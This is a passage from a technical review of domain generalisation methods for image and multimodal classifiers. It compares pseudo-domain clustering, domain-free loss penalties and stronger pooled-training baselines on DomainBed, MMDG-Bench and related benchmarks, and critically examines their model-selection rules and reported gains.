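The full method scored 0.30 points higher than the version with the true labels. Matsuura and Harada suggest that clusters suit the training better because they come from the network's own features, but the difference is too small to show this. The table has no margins of error. Zhou and colleagues report margins of about 0.6 points for pooled training on three of the four styles. If accuracy on each style varies between repetitions with a standard deviation of that size, the difference between two averages, each over five repetitions and four styles, has a standard error of about 0.19 points. Chance alone would then produce a gap of 0.30 or more in roughly one comparison in nine.

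The ranking also depends on the number of clusters. The full method scored 73.69% with two pseudo-domains and 74.01% with four, both below the version with true labels. The evidence does support the weaker conclusion that style clusters worked about as well as true labels on PACS, where the true domains are styles. The gain of about two points over pooled training is much larger than the assumed noise.

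To see what the clusters had captured, Matsuura and Harada calculated the normalised mutual information (NMI) between the clusters and the true domains. For two groupings U and V, it is

NMI(U, V) = 2 · I(U, V) / (H(U) + H(V))

where I is the information that one grouping gives about the other and H is the entropy of a grouping. NMI is 0 if the groupings are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. It was high for the true domains and low for the classes throughout training. The clusters also changed less and less from one epoch to the next.

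This basic method is still in use. *Granular Ball Guided Stable Latent Domain Discovery for Domain-General Crowd Counting* divides its images into many small groups, runs k-means on summaries of the groups, and matches the clusters between epochs. *C-DIRA* (2025), on recognising drivers' behaviour from images, chooses the number of clusters by the silhouette score, which is high when examples lie close to their own cluster and far from the others. A high score shows that the clusters are distinct, but they could still divide the images by something other than the domain.

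### Telling the classifier the pseudo-domain

A developer can also give the pseudo-domain to the classifier as an input instead of hiding it. This returns to an idea of Blanchard and colleagues, whose classifier used a sample of blood cells from the new patient. Thomas, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) proposed AdaClust, which takes this approach, in *Adaptive Methods for Aggregated Domain Generalization*.

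1. Train a pretrained ResNet-50 for one epoch on the pool and compute the features of every image.
2. Find the directions along which the features vary most (principal component analysis). Drop the first few, on the assumption that they reflect the class, and the last, on the assumption that they are noise.
3. Run k-means on what remains, with several clusters per class.
4. Attach the centre of each image's cluster to the image's own features, and train the classifier on the combined list. Repeat the clustering after epochs 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

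For a new image, the classifier uses the nearest centre from training, so it needs only one image at a time. Thomas and colleagues tested the method on the five benchmarks in DomainBed. Its average accuracy was 64.9%, against 62.9% for pooled training and 64.1% for a similar method that uses the true domains. The gain was 3.8 points on PACS (87.0% against 83.2%) and 0.5 on OfficeHome. When both methods used SWAD, which averages the network's weights over the course of training, the average gain shrank to 0.7 points.

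A control experiment on four of the benchmarks suggests that the clusters help. Average accuracy was 68.0% for pooled training, 69.4% for AdaClust with its default settings and 67.1% for a version that attached a randomly chosen cluster centre. On a larger set of 1.1 million photographs from 62 domains, accuracy was 22.5% for pooled training, 23.4% for AdaClust and 23.5% for the method that used the true domains.

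The benchmark comparison is less clearly free of domain labels. According to the results table, settings were chosen by leave-one-domain-out validation and IRM needs no domain labels, but both IRM and this kind of validation require them.

Thomas and colleagues prove an error bound as well. For K source domains, m examples from each and G clusters, it is proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to

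G^(−1/d*) + 1/√m + 1/√K

The last two terms also appear in bounds for methods that use domain labels. The first term comes from using clusters instead, and d* measures how many dimensions the features need to describe the differences between domains. With 35 clusters, the first term is 0.17 if d* is 2 and 0.70 if d* is 10. Adding clusters reduces this term but does not make up for having too few source domains.

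### Features from image generators

Clustering can find the domains only if they are prominent in the features. ImageNet classifiers learn to group pictures by object, so their features tend to cluster by class. *What's in a Latent?* (Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2025) instead used diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise. These models have to reproduce style, lighting and layout, and their training doesn't reward grouping pictures by class.

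Their method, GUIDE, clusters the features of a frozen pretrained model. It then translates each cluster centre into the feature space of a ResNet-50 classifier and attaches it to the image's features, as AdaClust does. Each cell of the table gives the NMI between the clusters and the true domains, followed by the change in accuracy compared with pooled training. DiT and Stable Diffusion 2.1 are diffusion models, and CLIP is trained to match images with captions.

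| Dataset | DiT | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | ResNet-50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.85, +3.3 | 0.82, +3.1 | 0.59, +1.0 | 0.54, +0.9 |
| VLCS | 0.58, +1.9 | 0.26, +0.4 | 0.22, −0.3 | 0.01, +0.2 |
| OfficeHome | 0.25, +1.2 | 0.28, +1.4 | 0.08, −1.5 | 0.12, −2.6 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.22, +1.2 | 0.55, +4.3 | 0.25, +2.8 | 0.01, +0.4 |

In every row, the features that matched the true domains best also gave the largest gain. The relation is weaker if we include two other models that Thomas and Ghadiyaram tested. DINOv2 had the highest NMI on OfficeHome (0.38) but gained only 1.1 points, and a masked autoencoder gained 3.2 points on Terra Incognita with an NMI of 0.21.

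These gains are probably overestimates. Thomas and Ghadiyaram tried up to three numbers of clusters and reported the one with the best test accuracy for each target domain. This is oracle selection, which a developer could not do for an unseen domain. The diffusion models' training data may also have included pictures like the test images. On PACS, attaching the raw diffusion features without clustering gained 1.3 points, so clustering accounted for about two of the 3.3 points gained.

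### Soft domains and random ones

*Compound Domain Generalization via Meta-Knowledge Encoding* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses "compound" to describe a training pool whose domains are mixed and unlabelled. Its method, COMEN, lets an image belong partly to several pseudo-domains, which limits the harm from a wrong assignment. A small network turns the channel means and standard deviations into a probability for each pseudo-domain. The classifier then normalises its features separately for each pseudo-domain, using averages weighted by these probabilities. In a second stage, COMEN averages the features of each class in each pseudo-domain and trains the network to keep averages of the same class together and those of different classes apart.

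COMEN reached an average accuracy of 85.7% on PACS with ResNet-18, compared with 79.1% for pooled training. Accuracy on sketches rose from 70.3% to 84.5%, which is again more than half of the total gain across the four domains. Chen and colleagues took the baseline figures from earlier papers.

They also replaced the style-based step with a random division of the images into pseudo-domains. This version still reached 82.6%, so 3.5 of the 6.6 points came from the second stage without meaningful domains, and the style-based step added the other 3.1. Matsuura and Harada did not run this control, so part of their method's gain may come from the regularising effect of an extra loss. However, the poor result with clusters of raw features suggests that the quality of the grouping matters.

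### A prompt for each latent domain

CLIP classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". Prompt learning replaces the words around the class name with learned vectors. In *Latent Domain Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, Li, Gholamzadeh Khoee and Yu (2025) learn a separate set of vectors for each of three clusters of images, and another set that all clusters share. To stop the images from clustering by class, they first train a small network to produce features from which the class is hard to predict.

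For a new image, the method combines the text features fᵏₛ of class k from all clusters s:

f̃ₖ = Σₛ αₛ · fᵏₛ

The weight αₛ is larger the closer the image lies to the centre of cluster s. The method averaged 78.85% on four benchmarks, compared with 74.05% for CLIP without any training and 77.92% for CoOp, which learns a single prompt for all images. On Terra Incognita, the method scored 47.65%, below the 50.40% of CoCoOp, which adjusts the prompt to each image.

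On OfficeHome, replacing the clusters with true domain labels gave 84.53% accuracy, against 85.13% for the full method. Weighting all three clusters equally gave 85.05%, so weighting them by their similarity to the image added only 0.08 points, well inside the method's margin of 0.32. Most of the benefit seems to come from learning several prompts and averaging them.

The researchers also counted an image as correct if at least one of the three prompts classified it correctly. By this measure, accuracy would be 3.0 points higher on OfficeHome and 12.1 points higher on Terra Incognita. They attribute the second gap to specialised prompts, some of which may work on infrared night pictures but fail on other images. The measure overstates what better weights could achieve, because three classifiers that err on different images would score well even if nobody could tell which one to trust.

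### Penalties that need no domains

Other methods do without pseudo-domains and add a single term to the loss. The alignment loss of Zhang and colleagues pulls the predictions for images of the same class towards their average. If pᵢ is the vector of predicted class probabilities for image i, and μ(c) is the average of these vectors over the images of class c in the current batch B(c), the loss is

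Σ_c (1/|B(c)|) · Σ_{i in B(c)} ‖pᵢ − μ(c)‖²

They combined it with a second technique, which scrambles the parts of each training image that matter least to the prediction. The combination scored 82.10% on PACS, against 80.94% for pooled training, and improved on every style.

*Domain Agnostic Conditional Invariant Predictions for Domain Generalization* (Wang, Pan and Shi, 2024) introduces DRM, a method based on the idea that a model's predictions vary more between subsets of the data if it relies on spurious features. DRM keeps a running average of the predictions for each class and penalises the distance between it and the current batch's average. It also replaces the last layer with a Bayesian one, which draws its weights at random from a learned distribution. The table compares DRM with other methods on the same ResNet-18 network. Only CORAL, which matches the feature statistics of the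 source domains, uses domain labels.

| Method | What it adds to pooled training | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | Nothing | 80.51 | 74.57 | 58.67 |
| RSC | Mutes the features the classifier relies on most | 80.00 | 74.25 | 62.97 |
| SD | Penalises large outputs | 82.24 | 74.95 | 63.20 |
| SelfReg | Draws features of the same class together | 81.82 | 75.25 | 62.73 |
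| SAGM | Seeks solutions that tolerate small changes in the weights | 82.32 | 74.80 | 61.30 |
| DRM | Penalises unstable class predictions | 82.63 | 76.12 | 63.03 |
| CORAL | Aligns the labelled domains | 82.54 | 74.00 | 62.74 |

DRM leads SD by 0.4 points on PACS, where the margins are 0.6 and 1.0. Wang and colleagues tuned DRM on PACS and mostly left the other methods at their default settings, which favours DRM. In their ablation, the penalty alone raised accuracy on PACS from 80.5% to 80.6%, the Bayesian layer alone raised it to 81.4%, and the two together raised it to 82.6%.

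Such penalties cannot reliably find invariant features in pooled data. Every batch is a random sample from the same mixture, so the average prediction for a class differs between batches only by chance, and the penalty mainly discourages variation in predictions within a class. Colored MNIST violates Wang and colleagues' assumption that spurious features vary more within a class than invariant ones do. Colour matches the class 85% of the time and shape 75%, so predictions have a variance of 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.13 if based on colour and 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19 if based on shape. The penalty would therefore favour colour, the spurious feature.

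### A test on photographs alone

PACS suits these methods because its domains differ in style. VLCS is a harder test of the assumption that the important differences between domains are differences of style, since all its domains consist of photographs. With two pseudo-domains and AlexNet, Matsuura and Harada's method raised average accuracy on VLCS only from 73.39% to 73.88%. Accuracy rose by 0.8 points on Caltech101, 0.9 on LabelMe and 0.4 on SUN09, and fell by 0.05 on VOC2007. The average gain was even smaller with more pseudo-domains. The other methods also gained less on VLCS than on PACS.

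| Method | Gain on PACS | Gain on VLCS |
|---|---|---|
| Matsuura and Harada (AlexNet, two pseudo-domains) | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| AdaClust | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| COMEN | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| GUIDE with DiT features | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| DRM | 2.1 | 1.6 |

Smaller gains on VLCS are not enough to refute the assumption, because there is less accuracy to regain. In the 2017 experiments, the shift reduced accuracy about half as much on VLCS as on PACS. Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation, that the VLCS domains look alike because they differ mainly in the type of camera. Their control experiment is more informative. With random pseudo-domains, COMEN reached 74.4% on VLCS, so the style-based step added only 0.6 points, compared with 3.1 on PACS.

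Measuring style by each channel's mean and standard deviation also limits these methods, because these statistics cover the whole image and discard information about where things are. According to Thomas and Ghadiyaram, the collections in VLCS differ in composition and object size, and the objects in Caltech101 are centred. The statistics capture such differences poorly.

A network's features can contain domain information that clustering misses. On VLCS, clusters of CLIP features had a normalised mutual information (NMI) of only 0.01 with the true domains, but a small classifier trained on domain labels identified which of the four collections a photograph came from with 83.9% accuracy, using the same features. K-means groups images by whatever varies most in the features, and in CLIP's features that is not the difference between collections.

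DiT features did much better on VLCS, with an NMI of 0.58, which Thomas and Ghadiyaram attribute to the model capturing an image's overall layout. On Terra Incognita, where the domains differ in vegetation and terrain, Stable Diffusion features matched the domains best and DiT features did poorly. The choice of features thus determines which divisions the clusters follow, and Thomas and Ghadiyaram could identify the right choice for each dataset only by using its domain labels or test accuracy.

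## Controlled comparisons with plain pooled training

The style-based methods gained a few points on PACS, and researchers usually measured each gain against their own run of plain pooled training. Those runs differ so much between groups that the published gains are hard to compare. Matsuura and Harada reprinted the pooled baseline reported with each earlier method. All the results below use AlexNet on the same four folds of PACS.

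| Method | Uses domain labels | Pooled baseline in the same paper | Method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDDG | Yes | 65.27 | 68.88 | 3.61 |
| TF | Yes | 67.05 | 69.21 | 2.16 |
| MLDG | Yes | 67.24 | 70.01 | 2.77 |
| D-SAM | Yes | 70.52 | 71.20 | 0.68 |
| JiGen (jigsaw puzzles) | No | 71.52 | 73.38 | 1.86 |
| Matsuura and Harada, three pseudo-domains | No | 72.25 | 74.38 | 2.13 |

The methods gain 0.7 to 3.6 points over plain pooled training, but their pooled-training baselines differ by up to 7.0 points, even though the algorithm is nominally the same in every row. Sorting the methods by accuracy gives the same order as sorting them by baseline, so the ranking of methods also ranks their training set-ups. All four methods that use domain labels score below Matsuura and Harada's pooled training, which does not use them. On VLCS, the baselines range from 63.85 to 73.39. CCSA gained 6.3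 points over the lowest baseline but still finished 3.2 points below the highest.

Reported baselines for plain pooled training still vary between papers. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports 83.8% on PACS, compared with 85.7% in the first version of DomainBed. Its new method, MESSI, scored 86.0%, a gain of 2.2 points over its own baseline and 0.3 over DomainBed's. The two papers may have used different networks, in which case DomainBed's figure is not a fair reference.

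### The design of DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed to remove such differences. They released it in 2020 and presented it at ICLR in 2021. The first version contains seven datasets: the five usual image benchmarks, Colored MNIST, and Rotated MNIST, where each domain rotates the digits by a different angle between 0° and 75°. Each of the 31 domains across the seven datasets serves once as the target.

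Every algorithm starts from the same network and uses the same random changes to the training images. Besides plain pooled training, the first version has eight algorithms, all of which use domain labels:

- GroupDRO and IRM work as described earlier, with the true domains as their groups.
- Mixup trains on blends of images from two different domains.
- MLDG rehearses the test by simulating a shift between source domains during training.
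- DANN, C-DANN, CORAL and MMD make the features of different domains alike. DANN and C-DANN use a second network that tries to guess the domain, while CORAL and MMD compare the feature distributions directly.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried twenty random combinations of settings for each algorithm and target, then repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits. A method can win because its random search happened to find good settings, and repeating only the final training run would not have revealed this.

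The study trained 45,900 networks, of which the 31 targets account for 16,740 (31 × 9 × 20 × 3). Most of the rest presumably come from leave-one-domain-out selection, which needs extra models.

### Three ways to choose the settings

Training with twenty combinations of settings produces twenty models, and a developer has to pick one without knowing how they perform on the target domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider an algorithm incomplete without a rule for this choice, and they compare three such rules.

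1. Pooled source validation: set aside a fifth of each source domain, merge these parts, and choose the model with the highest accuracy on them. This rule needs no domain labels.
2. Leave-one-domain-out selection: for each combination of settings, train one model per source domain with that domain held out, and average the accuracies on the held-out domains. Choose the combination with the highest average and train again on all the sources.
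3. Oracle selection: choose the model with the highest accuracy on a fifth of the target domain. A developer facing an unseen domain could not do this, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not count it as a valid test. They limit the damage by allowing only twenty looks at the target per algorithm and by using the final checkpoint of each run.

### Results and the value of domain labels

The table shows average accuracy over the seven datasets for pooled training and for the best of the eight other methods. The last two columns leave out Colored MNIST.

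| Selection rule | Pooled training | Best rival | Pooled training, six datasets | Same rival, six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled source validation | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 69.5 | 69.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 64.7 (MMD) | 68.7 | 68.4 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.4 (MMD) | 70.7 | 70.4 |

No other method beat pooled training by as much as one point under any rule. MMD's lead under the second and third rules came entirely from Colored MNIST, and it was slightly behind on the other six datasets. CORAL was more consistent, leading pooled training on those six datasets by 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3 points under the three rules. Some methods did much worse than pooled training on DomainNet, where GroupDRO scored 33.7% and IRM 35.7% with pooled source validation, compared with 41.2% for pooled training.

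Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude only that substantial gains over pooled training were hard to get on these datasets. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) says that DomainBed compared 15 methods, and also reports that none had a consistent and significant advantage over pooled training. It adds that in a second large benchmark, neither IRM nor a deep version of CORAL beat pooled training on any dataset.

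All eight rivals use domain labels and the pooled training loss does not, so the comparison also gives a rough estimate of how much the labels help. With these algorithms and shifts like those in the six datasets, the labels raised accuracy by less than a point on average, so a developer without them loses little. The result also weakens the case for pseudo-domains, because even a method that recovered the true domains perfectly would recover information that helped little in these tests. When clustering gains three or four points on PACS, much of the gain may come from regularisation or from a weak baseline.

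DomainBed draws equal batches from each source domain, so even its pooled baseline may benefit a little from the domain labels. The labels also mattered on Colored MNIST under two of the three model-selection rules. With oracle selection, IRM scored 70.2% and pooled training 58.5%. With leave-one-domain-out selection, MMD scored 42.6% and pooled training 34.2%, both below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. With pooled source validation, all nine algorithms scored between 51.5% and 52.0%. A model that ignores colour loses accuracy on the source domains, so a validation set drawn from those domains favours models that rely on colour.

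### Accuracy on the line

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the near-ties come from the benchmarks. On many of them, models with higher accuracy on the source domains also have higher accuracy on the target. Researchers call this pattern accuracy on the line. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* gives a definition from Miller and colleagues (2021). If A_S(f) and A_T(f) are the accuracies of model f on new source data and on the target, the pattern holds when, for some slope a and small error ε,

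|Φ⁻¹(A_S(f)) − a · Φ⁻¹(A_T(f))| ≤ ε for every model f

The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. The slope a is positive when target accuracy tends to rise with source accuracy.

A method that discards spurious features usually loses some source accuracy. If every model lies near a rising line when target accuracy is plotted against source accuracy, the method must also lose target accuracy, so it can only score worse on the benchmark. This can happen even when the domains contain a spurious cue. In the earlier example, colour matches the class 85% of the time in the pooled sources and shape 75%. Suppose colour matches 80% of the time in the target. Colour is still spurious, because its reliability changes, but a classifier that uses colour gets 80% right and one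 that uses shape gets 75%. Ignoring colour improves target accuracy only if colour matches the class less than 75% of the time in the target.

Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears under these conditions. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a forerunner of that work, states one such condition, that the non-causal correlation must reverse in the target domain or become sufficiently weak. Colored MNIST meets this condition by construction.

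In *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Sanmi Koyejo gives the example of a model trained to detect collapsed lungs in medical images. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss patients who have not yet been treated, for whom detection matters most.

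Salaudeen and colleagues audited leading datasets, including several from DomainBed and WILDS, and found that most show accuracy on the line. They call these benchmarks misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations, and suggest building new ones around natural interventions such as a pandemic.

There is another way to read the audit. If researchers collect many real shifts and pooled training copes with most of them, perhaps harmful reversals are simply uncommon. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* disputes this with OODSelect, the search algorithm mentioned earlier. For each dataset, the researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models of many designs. The algorithm then gives each target example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and minimises

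corr(source accuracy, accuracy on the selected examples) + λ · (S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

The first term is the correlation across models after applying Φ⁻¹, and the second keeps the number of selected examples close to a chosen size S. The table gives the largest selection for which the correlation was still about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Target | Target examples | Largest selection | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
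| PACS | Sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |
| Terra Incognita | One camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Camelyon17 | Fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| VLCS | LabelMe | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17 | Fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| CivilComments | Comments about particular groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Chest X-rays | One hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |

Over the full targets, the correlation was 0.81 on PACS, 0.89 on Terra Incognita and 0.86 on the chest X-rays. The researchers measured the correlations on models not used in the search. On the chest X-rays, the negative correlation weakened but persisted when the search and the test used different families of networks. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the negative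 correlation.

The selections are good evidence that misleading cues do harm in ordinary benchmarks. They do not show that discarding the cues would raise accuracy over the whole target, where the positive correlation still holds. A hospital would choose a different model depending on whether it cared more about its average patient or the patients in the selection.

The argument explains the near-ties on PACS well, since only 6% of the sketches count against the models with the best source accuracy. It is a weaker defence of the rival methods, because on Colored MNIST, where the cue does reverse, none of them beat pooled training when models were selected by pooled source validation, and all did worse than guessing under leave-one-domain-out selection.

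### Stronger versions of pooled training

DomainBed may also have underrated the baseline. *ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) tuned parts of the training that DomainBed had left fixed. A typical model is pretrained on a large general collection and then trained on the source domains, but the general collection may resemble the target more than the sources do. For instance, a network might be pretrained on photographs, trained further on sketches, and then have to classify photographs again. Training on the sketches could make it forget what it learned from the photographs.

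1. Start from weights whose original training used AugMix, a strong form of image augmentation, in place of the older standard weights.
2. Train only the new final layer for several hundred steps, with the rest of the network frozen. A new layer makes large errors at first, and correcting them would otherwise disturb the pretrained features.
3. Train the whole network until accuracy on held-out source data stops improving, then cut the learning rate to a tenth. Do this twice and stop at the third plateau.
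4. Train again for the same length of time on all the source data, including the held-out part.
5. Use the average of the weights from all the training steps as the final network.

The fifth step belongs to a wider family of methods that need no domain labels and seek flat minima, solutions where the loss barely rises if the weights change a little. The usual intuition is that a new domain shifts the loss surface, and a small shift raises the loss less in a wide valley than in a narrow one. Averaging also keeps the weights closer to their starting point and acts like a vote among many versions of the network.

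The table gives average accuracy with a ResNet-50 on the five image benchmarks. These figures are not comparable with the seven-dataset averages above. SWAD and DiWA also average weights, SWAD within one training run and DiWA across several. MIRO keeps the features close to those of the pretrained network.

| Training | Domain labels in the loss | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | No | 64.2 |
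| Pooled training with CORAL | Yes | 64.5 |
| Pooled training with SWAD | No | 66.9 |
| Pooled training with SWAD and CORAL | Yes | 67.3 |
| Pooled training with DiWA | No | 68.0 |
| Pooled training with MIRO and SWAD | No | 68.1 |
| ERM++ | No | 68.9 |
| ERM++ with DiWA | No | 69.3 |
| ERM++ with MIRO | No | 69.4 |

CORAL, the most consistent DomainBed method that uses domain labels, adds 0.3 points of accuracy to pooled training and 0.4 to SWAD. SWAD alone adds 2.7 points to pooled training, and ERM++ adds 4.7. Other methods add less to ERM++ than to ordinary pooled training. DiWA, for example, adds 3.8 points to ordinary pooled training but only 0.4 when combined with ERM++.

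ERM++ gained 7.1 points on OfficeHome, 6.8 on DomainNet and 5.6 on PACS, but only 0.7 on VLCS. Its lead over MIRO with SWAD is confounded by its better pretrained weights, and it scores lower than that combination on VLCS (78.0% against 79.6%) and Terra Incognita (51.2% against 52.9%). Retraining on all the source data accounts for 1.2 points of the average gain, nearly all of it from DomainNet, where accuracy rose from 45.8% to 50.8%.

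Teterwak and colleagues fill each batch with equal parts from every source domain, as DomainBed does. A developer whose pool has no domain labels would have to draw batches at random, and the effect of this on ERM++ is unknown.

### MMDG-Bench

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, May 2026) extended this kind of comparison to models that combine several types of input, such as video and sound. Its benchmark, MMDG-Bench, covers six datasets and three tasks.

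- The first task is to recognise actions. EPIC-Kitchens has eight kinds of action filmed by people wearing cameras in three kitchens, and HAC has seven actions performed by humans, animals and cartoon characters.
- The second is to diagnose faults in a motor from its vibration and sound. The four domains are operating conditions with different rotation speeds.
- The third is to judge from video, sound and text whether a speaker's sentiment is positive or negative. Each of three datasets is a domain, and one of them is in Chinese.

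The benchmark compares pooled training with eight specialised methods on 95 combinations of sources, target and inputs. Dong and colleagues tried each method with its default settings and ten random alternatives, chose among these by pooled source validation, and trained the chosen version with two more random seeds. In all, they trained 7,402 networks. They also trained an in-domain reference on each target, which they call an oracle, but this differs from DomainBed's oracle selection.

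The table gives mean accuracy over the leave-one-domain-out folds. The action results are for video with sound.

| Data | Pooled training | Best specialised method | Gain | In-domain reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens | 59.78 | 64.87 (MBCD) | 5.09 | 71.05 |
| HAC | 68.93 | 70.95 (MOOSA) | 2.02 | 92.81 |
| Motor faults | 69.90 | 78.23 (MOOSA) | 8.33 | 99.87 |
| Sentiment | 65.63 | 66.60 (MOOSA) | 0.97 | 75.22 |

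Dong and colleagues describe the gains over pooled training as marginal. This fits HAC and sentiment, but the gains of five points on EPIC-Kitchens and eight on motor faults are larger than any in DomainBed's averages. However, the best method changes from task to task. MBCD was the best on EPIC-Kitchens but the worst of all nine methods on motor faults, at 69.14%. Picking the best of the eight specialised methods after seeing the target scores also overstates their advantage, because a developer has to choose beforehand.

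MOOSA, which adds training tasks such as predicting one type of input from another, is the strongest candidate for a reliable gain. It beat pooled training in all four rows, including EPIC-Kitchens, where it scored 63.76%. On HAC, its lead of 2.02 points is close to the standard deviations between seeds (1.26 points for MOOSA and 1.59 for pooled training). However, MOOSA ranked first or second under each of the three seeds, while pooled training ranked between fifth and seventh.

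The lead over pooled training shrank or disappeared when Dong and colleagues repeated the two action tests with transformers, a newer type of network, instead of convolutional networks. MOOSA scored about a point below pooled training on both datasets, with 54.94% against 56.01% on EPIC-Kitchens and 73.81% against 74.73% on HAC. MBCD's lead on EPIC-Kitchens shrank from 5.09 points to 0.69. A gain that depends on the network may reflect how well a method suits that network more than how well it handles the shift between domains.

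MMDG-Bench is a weaker test than DomainBed of whether domain labels help. Most of its specialised methods try to balance the inputs, for example so that video does not dominate sound, and at least one needs no domain labels.

The variety of sources matters in this benchmark. When Dong and colleagues trained on one kitchen instead of two, the average accuracy of pooled training fell from 59.78% to 51.25%. This 8.5-point drop is larger than the 5.1-point gain from switching to the best method, though some of it comes from having less training data rather than from losing a second domain.

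Pretraining made a larger difference on HAC. CLIP, without training on the source domains, scored 91.08%, about 20 points above MOOSA and close to the in-domain reference. On EPIC-Kitchens, pooled training on the other kitchens did better, scoring 59.78% against 39.71% for the best of five pretrained models, a version of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL.

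## How the leave-one-domain-out design shapes the conclusions

DomainBed and MMDG-Bench both use the leave-one-domain-out test. Researchers who run the test must still decide how to choose the settings, whether to choose them separately for each target, what counts as an independent result, and which domains to collect. Each decision can change which method appears better.

### Choosing settings by holding out a source

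Leave-one-domain-out selection repeats the test inside the training data by holding out each source domain in turn. It requires a domain label for every training image, not only the validation images, because holding out cartoons, for example, means removing every cartoon from the training set. A developer without domain labels therefore cannot use it, but can use a random validation split of the pooled data, which requires only class labels.

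The leave-one-domain-out test and the selection rule have almost the same name, which causes confusion. Thomas and colleagues write that they select models by leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, but they then describe the outer test, with a random 80–20 split inside each domain for validation. So they probably chose their settings on pooled source data.

The selection rule has a poor reputation because of its results in DomainBed. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021), a thesis, omits the rule because it needs the most computation and performed worst in DomainBed. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising activities from sensor data, also omits it. The table breaks down the gap between this rule and pooled source validation for plain pooled training, using Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's first-version figures.

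| Dataset | Pooled source validation | Leave-one-domain-out selection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 34.2 | −17.8 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.0 | 0.0 |
| VLCS | 77.4 | 76.8 | −0.6 |
| PACS | 85.7 | 83.3 | −2.4 |
| OfficeHome | 67.5 | 67.3 | −0.2 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2 | 46.2 | −1.0 |
| DomainNet | 41.2 | 40.8 | −0.4 |
| Average | 67.0 | 63.8 | −3.2 |

The differences add up to 22.4 points, of which Colored MNIST accounts for 17.8, or 79%. The average loss on the other six datasets is 0.8 points. The other algorithms show a similar pattern, and Colored MNIST accounts for 73% of the total loss across all nine. On the other six datasets, leave-one-domain-out selection still did worse on average for every algorithm, by between 0.2 points (CORAL) and 2.5 points (C-DANN).

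### What goes wrong on Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST has only three domains, so every fold has two source domains. Shape matches the class 75% of the time in all three domains. The table gives accuracy on each target domain.

| Target (how often colour matches the class) | Pooled training, pooled validation | Pooled training, leave-one-domain-out | Pooled training, oracle | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
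| 90% | 72.7 | 46.0 | 72.3 | 72.7 |
| 80% | 73.2 | 46.6 | 73.1 | 72.8 |
| 10% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 65.2 |

When the 90% domain is the target, colour matches the class 80% of the time in one source domain and 10% in the other, or 45% on average. Colour is therefore nearly useless for predicting the class in the pooled data, so a classifier trained on that data learns shape and gets 72.7% of the target right.

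Leave-one-domain-out selection trains on one source at a time. A network trained only on the 80% domain learns to follow colour, because colour is more reliable than shape there, and then gets about 10% right on the other source. A network trained only on the 10% domain learns the reversed colour rule and gets about 20% right on the 80% domain. A setting that trains both networks well therefore averages about 15%. If a setting is so bad that the networks learn nothing, perhaps because the learning rate is too low, it averages about 50%, so the developer selects it for the final network. The results fit this explanation, since 15 of the 18 scores from the nine algorithms on the 90% and 80% targets were between 40% and 55%.

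When there are only two source domains, each selection run trains on one of them. IRM cannot help in these runs because there are no domains to compare, so a classifier based on colour can meet its condition. With three or more source domains, each selection run still trains on at least two.

### Oracle selection and the ranking

With oracle selection on Colored MNIST, IRM averages 70.2% and pooled training 58.5%. The gap comes entirely from the fold in which the correlation between colour and label reverses, where IRM scores 65.2% and pooled training 30.0%. In the other two folds they differ by 0.4 points or less. Selecting on pooled source validation data misses the good IRM settings because classifiers that follow colour score higher on that data.

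Colored MNIST alone reverses the overall ranking of IRM and pooled training. With oracle selection, IRM's average accuracy is 0.3 points higher than pooled training's over all seven datasets, but 1.8 points lower over the other six.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, select models using a modified validation set rather than data from the target domain. They pair each validation image with one that has similar domain-related features but a different class, so that colour no longer predicts the class. When the training images were paired in the same way, ordinary training on the pooled domains reached an average accuracy of 71.2% on Colored MNIST and 69.7% on the reversed domain. The method needs domain labels to train the network that finds the domain-related features, so it does not suit pooled data without them.

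### Validation sets that imitate a shift without labels

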